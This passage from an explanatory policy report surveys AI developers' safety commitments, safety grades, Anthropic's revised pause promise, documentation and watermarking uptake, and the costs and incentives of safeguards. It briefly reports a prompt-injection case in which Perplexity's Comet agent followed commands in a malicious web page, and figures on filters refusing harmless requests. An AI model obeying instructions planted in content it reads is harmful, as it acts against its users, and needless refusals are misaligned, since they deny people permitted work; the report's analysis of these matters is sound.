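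Even a perfect score would not show that signing made a company safer. The researchers did not score companies' conduct before July 2023 or score any company that had declined to sign. Developers might have tested their models anyway to satisfy customers or prepare for European law. The same problem arose with the 33/50 programme, whose members were already cutting pollution faster than other companies before it began. A better test would also use the 30 items to score the signatories at an earlier date and similar developers that did not sign, such as xAI and Mistral.

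### Grades from the Future of Life Institute

The Future of Life Institute index from the summer of 2026 uses more recent evidence, collected up to 3 June. The institute's staff gathered public documents and survey answers on 37 indicators for nine companies. Seven outside experts then gave grades from A+ to F in six areas, though not every expert graded every area. One area was the quality of each company's safety framework:

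| Company | Overall grade | Overall score (maximum 4.3) | Grade for safety framework | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B− | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C− | Yes |
| Z.ai (Zhipu AI) | D− | 0.88 | D− | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 | D− | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | No |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | No |
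| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | No |

(OpenAI's overall grade is C in the index's table but C+ in its text. Its score falls just short of the 2.3 that corresponds to a C+.)

These grades also depend on matters such as military work, whistleblower protection and how well models do on standard safety tests, so they don't measure the share of promises each company kept.

The institute also campaigns on AI risk, and its views affect what it measures. One indicator is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable. A company could reject that proposal and still keep all of its own commitments. This indicator probably has little direct effect on the grades, since it is one of 37 and outside experts do the grading, but the institute also chose the other indicators and the experts.

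The five companies that answered the survey took the top five places. Answering was itself one of the indicators, and it gave the reviewers information they lacked about the other four. More careful companies may also be more willing to answer. Like the index, Wang and colleagues put Anthropic, OpenAI and Google at the top, but both methods reward disclosure, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it appears.

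The reviewers' comments are more useful than the grades for judging whether companies carry out their frameworks. xAI had no procedure connecting a crossed danger threshold to a decision about release. OpenAI's leaders could override the company's own Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI also disclosed that staff had been using a model widely inside the company before outside testers finished their work, so the testing could not protect against risks from that earlier use.

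Almost no company had an independent review of its safety evaluations. This may be starting to change. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, reports in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company has begun working with embedded evaluators, outside experts who are meant to have access similar to an employee's.

### How Anthropic's promise to pause changed

Anthropic has carried out at least one demanding promise. Its framework committed it to stronger safeguards for models that could help people make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic (2026) reports that it activated these safeguards, called ASL-3, in May 2025 as a precaution, because it could not determine from its tests whether its models had crossed that threshold.

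In the same month, however, Anthropic made the security part of ASL-3 easier to meet. According to the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the standard no longer required protecting model weights from sophisticated insiders, such as skilled employees. Anthropic reasoned that the weapons risk came mainly from large numbers of users getting around a model's safeguards, not from a few employees stealing the model.

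Anthropic's promise to pause development has changed much more. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, traces how the exceptions to this promise grew. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* gives the original wording.

| Version | What Anthropic promised | Exceptions and limits |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | To "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures fell behind | An "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe |
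| October 2024 | Not to train or release models without adequate safeguards | A rival that had crossed a danger threshold, or soon would, without equivalent safeguards |
| February 2026 | To delay a highly capable model if Anthropic has a clear lead, or if all close rivals have strong safeguards that it has yet to match | No promise to delay in other situations |

"Highly capable" is a demanding condition. It means roughly that a model could compress two years of AI progress into one.

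Anthropic's 2026 policy separates what the company will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It still promises to maintain ASL-3 safeguards, but protecting model weights from government-backed hackers is now only a recommendation.

Anthropic also added promises to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months and to maintain a public list of safety goals, which it says are not "hard commitments". One goal was to get better at finding ways around its own filters for chemical and biological weapons than all the outsiders it rewards for doing so. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company achieved this in October 2026, almost three months early. Anthropic sets these goals and judges its own progress, so this is weaker evidence than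 an outside check would be.

### Was Anthropic right to drop the promise?

Anthropic mainly argues that pausing alone could make the world less safe. If it stopped while others continued, it says, the least careful developers would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on advanced models. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive as saying unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

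Anthropic also found its thresholds hard to apply. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests could not show that the risk was high. This uncertainty made it harder to persuade governments and other developers to act. The company had also expected more regulation by this point, and some of the safeguards it had planned for later models might be impossible for one company to build.

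According to Williams and Freund, the old promise also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could have forced the company to pay for expensive safeguards or pause.

Critics reply that a safety promise is little use if a company can withdraw it when it becomes inconvenient. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider AI companies' safety promises worthless. Williams and Freund worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Under the old policy, doing so would have damaged its reputation, and a pause would have been a strong warning to governments. A report admitting high risk is likely to get less attention.

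They also argue that Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation if it believes no company can safely slow down alone. But on balance, they prefer an honest statement to a promise that Anthropic would not have kept. They had already thought the company was unlikely to pause.

Whether Anthropic broke its word depends partly on what it had promised about future changes. It always described the policy as open to revision, and it says the situation it feared, pausing while less careful rivals kept going, had not yet arisen. For forecasting, it matters little whether this counts as a broken promise. Outsiders wanted the promise to hold when it became hard to keep, and Anthropic withdrew it because it expected that to happen.

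### Weaker promises at other companies

The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened their promises to pause. They said that OpenAI's revised framework allows it to adjust its requirements in response to competitors' behaviour, that Google DeepMind had effectively cancelled the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and that Meta had retreated from its own commitments.

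The companies' reasons appear similar to Anthropic's. Semafor reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no single company can slow down without help from regulators.

METR had found conditions for halting development in eight published frameworks, including those of all four companies. So at least half of the companies with such conditions have weakened them. The share could be higher, because the institute's index does not cover every company with a framework.

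The same four companies once banned military uses of their models and later reversed those bans. But Anthropic also gave up a contract with the US Department of Defense rather than allow unrestricted use of its model, citing concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance.

Conditional promises may fail even if every developer would like to slow down. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive expressed support for a pause. But all of them wanted several companies in different countries, including the United States and China, to stop at the same time on terms everyone could verify, and none offered to stop first.

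In Granovetter's threshold model, adoption starts with an actor that doesn't wait for anyone else. If every developer waits for its rivals, no pause will begin unless something outside the model, such as a law or treaty, gets them to act together. Anthropic's original promise came closest to a commitment to pause without waiting for rivals, because its exception covered only an extreme emergency.

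### A delay that no promise required

In November 2026, nine months after dropping its promise, Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to protect the model's weights and make its behaviour safer. Anthropic may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models.

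A developer can therefore take a costly precaution it never promised. But this delay was easier for Anthropic than the pause it had once promised, because the company chose the timing and can end the delay when it likes. Investors also did not seem to expect the delay to harm the business much. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement, though other news may have contributed.

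Amodei still considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable, but writes that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed that AI could be safe. He has also proposed a law requiring developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait on its own, about a fifth as long as it would accept if its rivals had to wait too.

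## How often do smaller AI developers take basic precautions?

Only a few companies train models powerful enough to need a safety framework, but many thousands of developers release small models, image generators or products built on another company's model. These developers can take simpler precautions, such as writing down where a model fails or marking its pictures as AI-generated. Nearly all popular models come with some documentation, but fewer than one in five ordinary models seem to come with a description of their limitations.

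### Documentation on Hugging Face

Hugging Face is a website where anyone can publish an AI model for others to download. Developers can attach a model card, a page that explains how the model works, what it is for and where it may fail. The developer does the work of writing the card, but its warnings mostly help users and the people a model might harm.

*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) reports an early large count of model cards on Hugging Face. On 1 October 2022, 43% of the site's 74,970 models had a card, and those models received 90.5% of all downloads. Only 31% of the accounts that had published a model had written any cards. 17% of the cards had a section on limitations, so about 7% of all models had one.

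Cards have since become more common. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) found them on 67% of 1.86 million models. Warnings have remained less common. *RiskRAG* (2025) found that 64,000 of the site's 450,000 cards (14%) had a section on risks in July 2024, and only 2,672 of those sections were unique.

Two counts from 2026 seem to conflict on how often developers publish safety information. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) covers the 500 most-downloaded models on 11 January. Of these, 99.6% had a model card and 75% had safety information. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) covers 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each. Of these, 17% had a description of limitations and 10% had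 an assessment of safety risks.

Differences in method explain part of the gap. Chae and colleagues searched for words from a list of safety terms, so one vague warning could count. Erfan and colleagues used a program to extract information from model pages, and it probably missed some. It found no statement of intended use for any of the 97,940 models, although people who read the model cards find such statements easily.

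Popular models also have better cards. *Learning From the Best* (2026) reports that 12 of 18 popular cards had an explicit section on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse. In 2022, 39% of the 100 most popular cards had a limitations section, more than twice the rate for all cards. Within the top 500, however, Chae and colleagues found that downloads did not predict how much safety content a card had. The developer mattered more, with cards from Meta and Google using many more safety terms than cards for Alibaba's Qwen models.

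A missing risk section is less serious when a model has few dangers to describe, such as one that sorts film reviews into good and bad. But 84% of the models in Erfan and colleagues' sample generate text, which people can misuse in many more ways.

Developers can also publish an acceptable-use policy, which lists what users must not do with a model. Chae and colleagues found such a policy for 21% of the top 500 models, while 85% had a licence. Most licences were standard open-source ones, which do not allow such restrictions. A policy is also hard to enforce on an open-weight model.

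### Precautions that disappear when a model changes hands

Small developers often adapt someone else's model instead of training their own, and the original developer's precautions may not carry over. Laufer and colleagues compared adapted models with their originals and found that the original's model card, the document that describes the model, was on average about twice as long. About 30% of the adapted models had cards whose wording showed that a program had written at least part of the text.

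About 15% of the adapted models also had a different licence from the original, usually a more permissive one. Google's licence for its Gemma models, for example, prohibits certain uses and requires anyone who distributes an adapted version to include the same terms. Developers who changed the licence on adapted Gemma models most often chose a standard one without those restrictions, which may have breached Google's terms.

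An original developer's record can therefore overstate how well users are protected, because someone who downloads an adapted version may never see the warnings or the rules.

### Marking AI-generated images

An image generator can add a hidden mark that software detects or a visible label that people can read. Either helps viewers who might otherwise mistake a fake picture for a photograph, but the developer's customers may prefer pictures with no sign of where they came from.

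Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025) tested 50 widely used image generators in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*. They made at least two images with each, including one from a request for an obvious deep fake, and searched the files for hidden marks. They found marks in images from 19 generators (38%). That is far below the 84% average score for labelling among White House signatories whose models make images or audio.

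The results for individual systems show a large difference between companies that built their own model and everyone else:

| Type of system | Systems | Hidden mark on at least some images | Hidden mark on all images tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs on the company's own model | 10 | 8 (80%) | 8 (80%) |
| Uses another company's model, or doesn't name its model | 40 | 11 (28%) | 6 (15%) |

Three of the six systems in the last cell came from Microsoft, Canva and Mistral, so the rate among small companies was lower still.

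Stability AI and Black Forest Labs use a free program to add hidden watermarks to images from some of their models, but many of the systems built on those models produced unmarked images. Most of the marks that did exist were notes in the file's metadata, which social media sites often remove when someone uploads a picture.

Visible labels were rarer. Nine systems (18%) added one, but five of those let users remove it, in some cases by paying. Only four (8%) always labelled their images. Rijsbosch and colleagues think companies avoid labels because users dislike them, not because labels are expensive or difficult to add.

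Larger companies have more reason to use hidden marks. Many run a search engine or social network and benefit from recognising AI images there. They may also want to keep such images out of the training data for new models, since training on AI output can make a model worse.

The 38% may be slightly too low, because researchers can't detect a secret watermark without the right software. But they chose systems that ranked high in search results and app stores, and the rate may be lower among obscure generators.

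These tests took place before marking became compulsory in the European Union, but after the AI Act had passed, so companies knew the duty was coming. New generators have had to mark their output since 2 August 2026, and *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) notes that those already on the market had until 2 December. *AI Watermarking* (2026) describes the practice as "limited but growing" and most common for images. Any further increase in marking will be weak evidence of what companies do voluntarily.

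### Safety information about AI agents

An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks in several steps with little supervision, such as finding a flight and booking it. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) gathered public information on 30 prominent agents up to 31 December 2025. They looked for eight kinds of safety information on each agent, such as test results and protections against misuse, which made 240 entries in total. They found no information for 135 of them, or 56%.

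| What the developer had made public | Agents out of 30 |
|---|---|
| At least one security or compliance standard | Up to 25 |
| A way for outsiders to report flaws | 18 |
| A general safety or trust framework | 15 |
| Results of its own safety tests | Up to 5 |
| A safety report on the agent itself | 4 |
| Testing by an outside party | 3 |

The four agents with their own safety reports came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and the three with outside testing came from OpenAI and Anthropic. No agent from any other developer had either precaution.

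Most of those other developers are not small. To qualify for the index, an agent had to be very popular or have a developer that was prominent or worth at least $1 billion. Start-ups with less money and public attention probably disclose even less, although nobody has measured this.

Developers outside the leading labs still have reason to write their own safety reports, even though nearly all of the 30 agents run on a model that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google has already tested. An agent can fail in ways that a test of the model alone would not reveal. For example, security researchers found that Comet, Perplexity's web browser with a built-in agent, would follow commands written in a malicious web page. Perplexity has published research on preventing such attacks, but Staufer and colleagues found no safety evaluation of Comet itself.

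Developers may also have done work they did not publish. Staufer and colleagues gave every company four weeks to correct its entry, but only 23% replied in any form. The first edition, *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), also found limited information about safety. It used broader entry criteria, so comparing the two editions would not give a reliable trend.

### Transparency scores fell in 2025

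The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose, from the sources of their training data to how they handle misuse. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 41 in 2025, when the index covered 13 companies (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*).

Part of the fall comes from changes in the index. The researchers rewrote the questions and added companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. In 2024 they scored only companies that submitted a report about themselves, but in 2025 they also used public information to score six that had not. Companies that refuse to take part are likely to be less open.

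The fall isn't due only to new companies, because Amazon, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta and Mistral each scored lower than the year before, with drops ranging from 2 points for Amazon to 37 for Mistral. Some companies also stopped publishing information they had once disclosed. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, for example, gave figures for the computation, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

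Scores ranged from 95 for IBM to 14 for xAI and Midjourney. Small companies did not always do worse. Two fairly small developers, Writer and AI21 Labs, were alongside IBM in the top group, which averaged 78. The middle group averaged 36 and included all three leading labs. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs sell mainly to other businesses, which may ask more questions before they buy than consumers do.

The index covers much more than safety, so a high score does not show that a company tests its models well. A company with a low score may also still take some precautions. Midjourney got one of the two lowest scores but did put hidden marks on its images.

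### Management standards and government codes

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how organisations manage AI, and outside auditors can certify that they meet it. NIST, the US standards agency, publishes the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to finding and reducing AI risks. Both mainly cover an organisation's procedures, as ISO 14001 does for environmental management.

In a survey included in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, 36% of business leaders said the ISO standard influenced their use of AI, and 33% said the NIST framework did. A company can take ideas from a standard without following it, so these figures are not adoption rates. The survey also covered many industries, so most respondents probably use AI rather than develop it, and it left out China.

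In the same survey, the share of businesses with no policy on responsible AI fell from 24% to 11% in a year. These figures are also self-reported. Companies rated their own progress at an average of 2.3 on a scale from 1 to 4, where 2 means that an organisation is still putting its practices into effect. Having a policy is therefore weak evidence that a company follows it.

Smaller developers can also join two government-backed schemes: the G7's Hiroshima reporting framework, in which organisations describe how they manage AI risks, and Canada's voluntary code for generative AI. Neither has a fixed list of eligible organisations, so counting the participants doesn't give an adoption rate.

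### Is low cost enough?

If cost alone decided uptake, nearly everyone would take the cheapest precautions and few would take the expensive ones. The cost descriptions in this table are rough judgements:

| Precaution | Sample | Uptake | Cost to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stating a licence | 97,940 models, 2026 | 73% | Minutes |
| Any model card | 1.86 million models, 2025 | 67% | Minutes to an hour |
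| Hidden mark on images | 50 generators, 2025 | 38% | Low |
| Acceptable-use policy | 500 top models, 2026 | 21% | Low |
| Describing limitations | 97,940 models, 2026 | 17% | Under an hour |
| Permanent visible label | 50 generators, 2025 | 8% | Little money, but users dislike it |
| Security or compliance standard | 30 agents, 2025 | Up to 83% | High |
| Safety report on the agent | 30 agents, 2025 | 13% | High |
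| Outside safety testing | 30 agents, 2025 | 10% | High |

Uptake ranges from 8% to 73% for the cheap precautions and from 10% to about 83% for the expensive ones, so low cost is clearly not enough to ensure adoption. But the samples differ, and the agent developers are much richer than most publishers on Hugging Face. If small developers had to pay for outside testing, probably almost none would do it.

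Comparing sections of the same model card removes most of that problem, because the same people write them. In 2022, 74% of cards had a section on training, but only 17% had one on limitations. Effort may explain some of the gap, since Hugging Face users said the sections on limitations and uses were the hardest to write. But Liang and colleagues found that a detailed card, including its warnings, took an average of only 40 minutes to write.

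The timing comes from an experiment in which a Hugging Face employee wrote model cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. Downloads then rose moderately compared with similar models that got no new card. The original developers had therefore skipped a precaution that took little effort and would probably have benefited them, much like the people who never turned on two-factor login.

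Lack of knowledge may be a bigger obstacle than money for many smaller developers. Developers in the *RiskRAG* study said they usually focused on technical details and overlooked risks. In Stanford HAI's survey, 59% of businesses cited knowledge gaps as an obstacle to responsible AI, and 48% cited budgets.

Developers also disclose less when the results might put customers off. Almost all developers of the most advanced models publish scores on public tests of ability, but few publish scores on public safety tests. Stanford HAI looked for published scores on nine such safety tests for seven prominent models, and found scores on more than two only for Claude Opus 4.5. Running one more public test costs these companies very little. Many test safety privately, so the low rate is better evidence of how often developers disclose results than of how often they test.

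Meeting security and compliance standards is the main expensive precaution that developers commonly take. It often means paying an outside auditor, yet at least 25 of the 30 agents had a developer that documented at least one standard. Business customers commonly ask for compliance certificates before buying software, so a developer without one can lose sales. Few customers seem to ask for a safety report on an agent, which may be why few developers publish one.

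## What do AI safeguards cost a smaller developer, and who could share or impose that cost?

Testing a general-purpose model for dangerous abilities and documenting the results might cost a developer about €800,000. That is a small sum for a leading lab but could be a large share of a start-up's revenue. The cost of other safeguards, such as filters, rises with use of the model, though some of these have become much cheaper.

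### Tests, audits and paperwork

The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated how much a strict draft of the AI Act would add to developers' costs. The non-profit was arguing for stricter rules, but it chose assumptions meant to make the estimate high.

| | Model trained with 10<sup>24</sup> operations | Model trained with 10<sup>26</sup> operations |
|---|---|---|
| Internal tests | €362,500 | €644,042 |
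| Outside tests | €101,162 | €410,201 |
| Documentation and quality management | €360,000 | €360,000 |
| Total | €823,662 | €1,414,243 |
| Share of the investment in the model | 1.34% | 0.07% |

The internal tests for the smaller model would take two researchers and three legal and operations staff three months, at San Francisco salaries. The larger model needs about 33 times the investment, but its tests and paperwork cost only about 70% more.

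Even 1.34% of the investment may be too low an estimate for a start-up, because The Future Society assumed that every developer spends about €41 million a year on staff, whatever the size of its model. For a company with a tenth of that payroll, the same package would cost about 3.5% of the investment.

Running the tests also takes computing power. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) lists the price of running each of several AI agent tests once. RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems, costs $140 to $840. MLE-Bench, a set of 75 machine-learning competitions, costs about $5,500, and PaperBench, which asks an agent to replicate 20 research papers, costs about $9,500.

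One run of all three tests would therefore cost at most about $16,000, but a single run can be misleading. On a test of customer-service tasks, the agent's success rate fell from 60% in one run to 25% when it had to succeed eight times in a row. Running all three tests eight times would cost up to about $127,000. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* (Cottier, 2025) estimates that thorough testing of the newest abilities could cost millions of dollars a year.

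Outside audits may be hard to buy at any price. The Future Society's figure assumes a mature market in which auditors follow a routine. A July 2025 draft of California's SB 53 would have required yearly outside audits, but only from 2030, to give what a California Assembly analysis called a "nascent industry" time to grow. The law firm ZwillGen notes that the final law has no such requirement.

Official cost estimates mostly cover duties other than AI safeguards. According to *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act*, Germany's Federal Statistical Office estimated that complying with the Act would cost about $600,000 at first and $100,000 a year for each high-risk system, such as software that assesses job applicants. The EU's Code of Practice gives no cost estimate. The California Legislature's fiscal analysis of SB 53 lists costs to the state, such as enforcing whistleblower protections.

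California did estimate firms' costs under its new privacy rules, and the figures, set out in *How much might AI legislation cost in the U.S*, are much lower. A risk assessment would take 120 hours at an average of $56.40 an hour, or $6,768. Letting consumers opt out of automated decisions would take a programmer 240 to 360 hours, or $21,874 to $32,810. Each later year would cost 15–30% as much. A small firm without compliance staff might have to hire a consultant at $148 an hour, which would raise the cost of the risk assessment to $17,760.

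Such forecasts are often wrong. A proposed federal rule would have required developers of the largest models to report to the government every quarter. Officials expected this to take 5,000 hours a year across at most 15 companies, or about 333 hours each. Three trade associations called that far too low, though their members had a reason to exaggerate. When government auditors reviewed 200 official paperwork estimates in 2018, they found large errors in both directions.

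### Filters, security, delay and closed weights

A filter is a program that checks what users ask a model and what it answers. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first version of the company's filter cut the success rate of attempts to get around its safeguards from 86% to 4.4%. That version also raised computing costs by 23.7% and made the model refuse 0.38% more harmless requests. A stronger design, which read each answer together with the question, raised computing costs by 50%.

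The latest design, described in the paper *Constitutional Classifiers++*, adds about 1% to the compute needed to run the model. A check of the model's internal activity, which takes very little compute, screens every exchange and sends only suspicious ones to a more compute-intensive filter. The paper reports that this design uses one-fortieth of the compute of the stronger single filter. In a month of real use, the system refused 0.05% of harmless requests, compared with roughly 0.38% for the first version.

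A small developer may not get the same savings. The 1% figure excludes the cost of developing the system, including more than 1,700 hours of attempts to break it. The cheap check also needs access to the model's internal activity. A company that rents another developer's model over the internet usually lacks that access, so it has to rely on that developer's filters.

A developer can avoid the cost of building filters by using ready-made ones, but these can make a model less useful. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026), the smallest downloadable filter reduced usefulness by 0.8%, while combinations of two or more filters reduced it by 7% to 12%.

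Filters also make users wait, though better hardware could shorten the delay. Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026), in *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*, estimate that their start-up's chip, which it has not yet made, would return a filter's result in a millisecond or less, 38 to 39 times faster than a leading Nvidia processor.

The Future Society's total leaves out security for model weights. The cost of that security depends on whom the developer wants to keep out. Stopping ordinary criminals is much cheaper than stopping a government's hackers, which even Anthropic no longer promises to do alone.

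Delaying a release loses sales and can make the model worth less. Cottier found that the price of running a model at a given level of ability had fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year. Even at the slowest rate, the price would fall by about 42% during a three-month delay.

A developer that relies on filters also has to keep its model's weights private, because anyone who downloads the model can run it without the filters. A company that sells access over the internet may lose little by doing this, but a start-up that attracts users and researchers by giving its model away could lose most of them.

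### The same safeguards at four companies

Suppose four companies each release one model a year and spend 30% of their revenue on computing. Each buys The Future Society's smaller package of tests and paperwork and adds a filter that raises its computing costs by 1%.

| Yearly revenue | Tests and paperwork, share of revenue | Filter, share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| €2 million | 41% | 0.3% |
| €20 million | 4.1% | 0.3% |
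| €200 million | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| €2 billion | 0.04% | 0.3% |

Tests and paperwork are a fixed cost, so their share of revenue falls tenfold whenever revenue rises tenfold. The cost of running the filter grows with the business and becomes the larger of the two once revenue passes about €275 million.

With Anthropic's first filters, the last column would have been 7.1% for every company. Cheaper filters have helped companies of all sizes, but tests and paperwork were always the main obstacle for the smallest one. Audits and much of the security work are also largely fixed costs, while the sales lost to a delay grow with revenue.

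### A template that starts with cheap tests

A small company rarely needs the full package, because most small models cannot do anything catastrophic. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a draft policy that such a company can copy and adapt. It requires only cheap tests as long as three conditions hold:

1. The model scores below set limits on general tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming. The template suggests limits below the best scores of early 2024.
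2. It scores well below experts and leading models on cheap tests related to biological and chemical weapons, hacking and AI research.
3. The developer has not specially trained it on chemical or biological data.

The developer chooses the limits. For example, on one multiple-choice test about laboratory procedures, human experts score 79% and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 57%, so a cautious developer might set its limit at 40%.

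In this first stage, the developer publishes its scores with each new model. Every three to six months, it also gives an outside auditor its scores and a forecast of when its models might cross a limit.

If any condition fails, the developer takes on much more expensive duties. It has to test thoroughly for dangerous abilities at least every six months and get outside approval before training a more powerful model. It also has to pay for a yearly audit and strengthen its security and safeguards to match what its models can do. If it cannot confirm within four weeks that its security is adequate, it has to stop developing more advanced models.

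The example limits are now out of date. A start-up that adapts a recent open-weight model would probably exceed the early 2024 scores and face the expensive duties from the start. Developers can choose newer limits, but they can also avoid the cost by setting them too high.

Under the template, a developer can also argue that its model lacks a dangerous ability because it is no more capable in general than a model that someone has already tested. Small developers could then rely on the leading labs' results, as long as the labs publish them in enough detail.

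### Government money

Governments could pay part of the cost or reward developers that accept it. *Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel, 2026) proposed a tax credit for developers' safety research, another for customers who buy certified AI systems, preference in government contracts, and a presidential medal.

The research credit is modelled on the US Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which subsidised work on rare diseases. Hundreds of new drugs followed. Arbel argues that large AI companies, like drug companies, have plenty of money but need a reason to spend it differently. OpenAI, for instance, promised its safety team 20% of the computing power the company had secured, but later gave the team 1% to 2%.

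Many small developers would implement safeguards if they had the money, but a tax credit is worth nothing to a start-up that owes no tax, unless the government pays the credit in cash.

Companies could also relabel ordinary research as safety work, since making a model more capable often improves its safety scores. Arbel replies that developers already have strong reasons to spend on capabilities, so a modest credit would hardly be worth cheating for. That may be true of a leading lab, but a struggling start-up would be more tempted to cheat for the credit.

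Government contracts already influence developers, though not always towards more safeguards. Arbel cites Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of War as evidence that federal purchasing matters even to a leading company. In that dispute, the government wanted fewer restrictions on how it could use the model.

### Platforms and insurers

Hosting platforms could require their users to take a precaution, as GitHub did with two-factor login. About a third of the models on Hugging Face had no model card in 2025, so the site evidently doesn't require one. If it required a section on risks for every model it lists, many developers would probably paste in standard text, as they often do already.

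Hugging Face already helps reduce the cost of tests by letting users share detailed results in a common format and display them on a model's page. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* points out that developers, academics and auditors often pay separately for the same test. If four of them split the cost of one $9,500 PaperBench run equally, each would pay $2,375.

Cloud companies could ask for a safety framework from anyone who rents enough computing power to train a large model. A cloud company that did this alone might lose customers to a competitor.

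Insurers could charge careful developers less or refuse to cover careless ones, as they do with insurance against cyberattacks. *AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) reports that several ventures selling AI insurance had already started, but it also describes serious obstacles. Insurers have trouble judging how likely a model is to fail. Many products depend on the same few models, so one fault could produce claims from thousands of customers at once. The law on who is liable is also unsettled.

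An insurance discount may be too small to persuade a start-up to adopt safeguards. If a start-up pays €50,000 a year for insurance, a 20% discount saves it €10,000, about a tenth of what The Future Society estimated outside tests would cost. Insurers also have little reason to try to prevent losses above a policy's limit. If a policy pays at most €10 million, the insurer pays the same amount whether a disaster costs €10 million or €10 billion.

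### Customers and courts

Business customers can ask for safeguards in their contracts. The law firm Fisher Phillips advises employers to ask AI suppliers whether they comply with frameworks like those SB 53 requires. A start-up that the law doesn't cover may therefore have to answer similar questions to win a sale.

But customers mostly want protection for themselves. Tomei and colleagues report that some AI suppliers have kept up sales by promising unlimited compensation for customers' losses. Such a promise can satisfy customers without making the model safer for other people.

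Safety features don't always attract buyers, even when they protect the buyer. Arbel recounts that Ford offered seat belts for $9 in 1956 and gained no competitive advantage. Three years later, Volvo fitted a better belt as standard, and it eventually built its reputation on safety, but a start-up may run out of money before such a reputation brings in sales.

Courts could make it expensive to skip a precaution. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that voluntary standards can already carry legal weight in the United States. A company is negligent if it fails to take reasonable care, and following common practice isn't always enough. In a 1932 case, a court held a tugboat's owner at fault for not having a working radio receiver on board. Most tugboats had none, but the court reasoned that a radio cost little compared with the lost cargo.

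A court could similarly treat NIST's AI Risk Management Framework as evidence of what a reasonable developer does. A developer that had skipped a cheap precaution could not then defend itself just by showing that most of its competitors had skipped it too. It would be harder to argue that a small company whose model posed little danger should have paid for an expensive audit.

Lawsuits remain a weak incentive when harm is hard to trace or exceeds what a company owns. California's SB 53 gives no private party except whistleblowers a right to sue, according to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*, so it does little to help victims sue. The state's Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, as Fisher Phillips notes, but only from developers the law covers. The European Union abandoned a proposed directive on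 AI liability in early 2025.

Kierans and colleagues propose limiting the liability of developers that earn a safety certificate, drawing on the US law that caps nuclear operators' liability. The cap would reward certification but leave victims of the worst disasters without full compensation.

### Does this pressure favour large firms and closed models?

Large companies can spread fixed costs over more revenue, so any pressure to test and document models could help them against smaller rivals. The German AI Association's *Digital Omnibus on AI* argues that European rules place a disproportionate burden on start-ups and smaller firms.

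A common response is to exempt small developers. *SB 53 FAQs*, written before the law passed, estimates that a training run large enough to count under SB 53 would cost in the high tens of millions of dollars, which an early-stage start-up could not afford. As computing gets cheaper, smaller companies will be able to do training runs that large. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) therefore recommends that lawmakers keep thresholds under review. It also favours similar rules across states, so that developers don't have to comply with many different ones.

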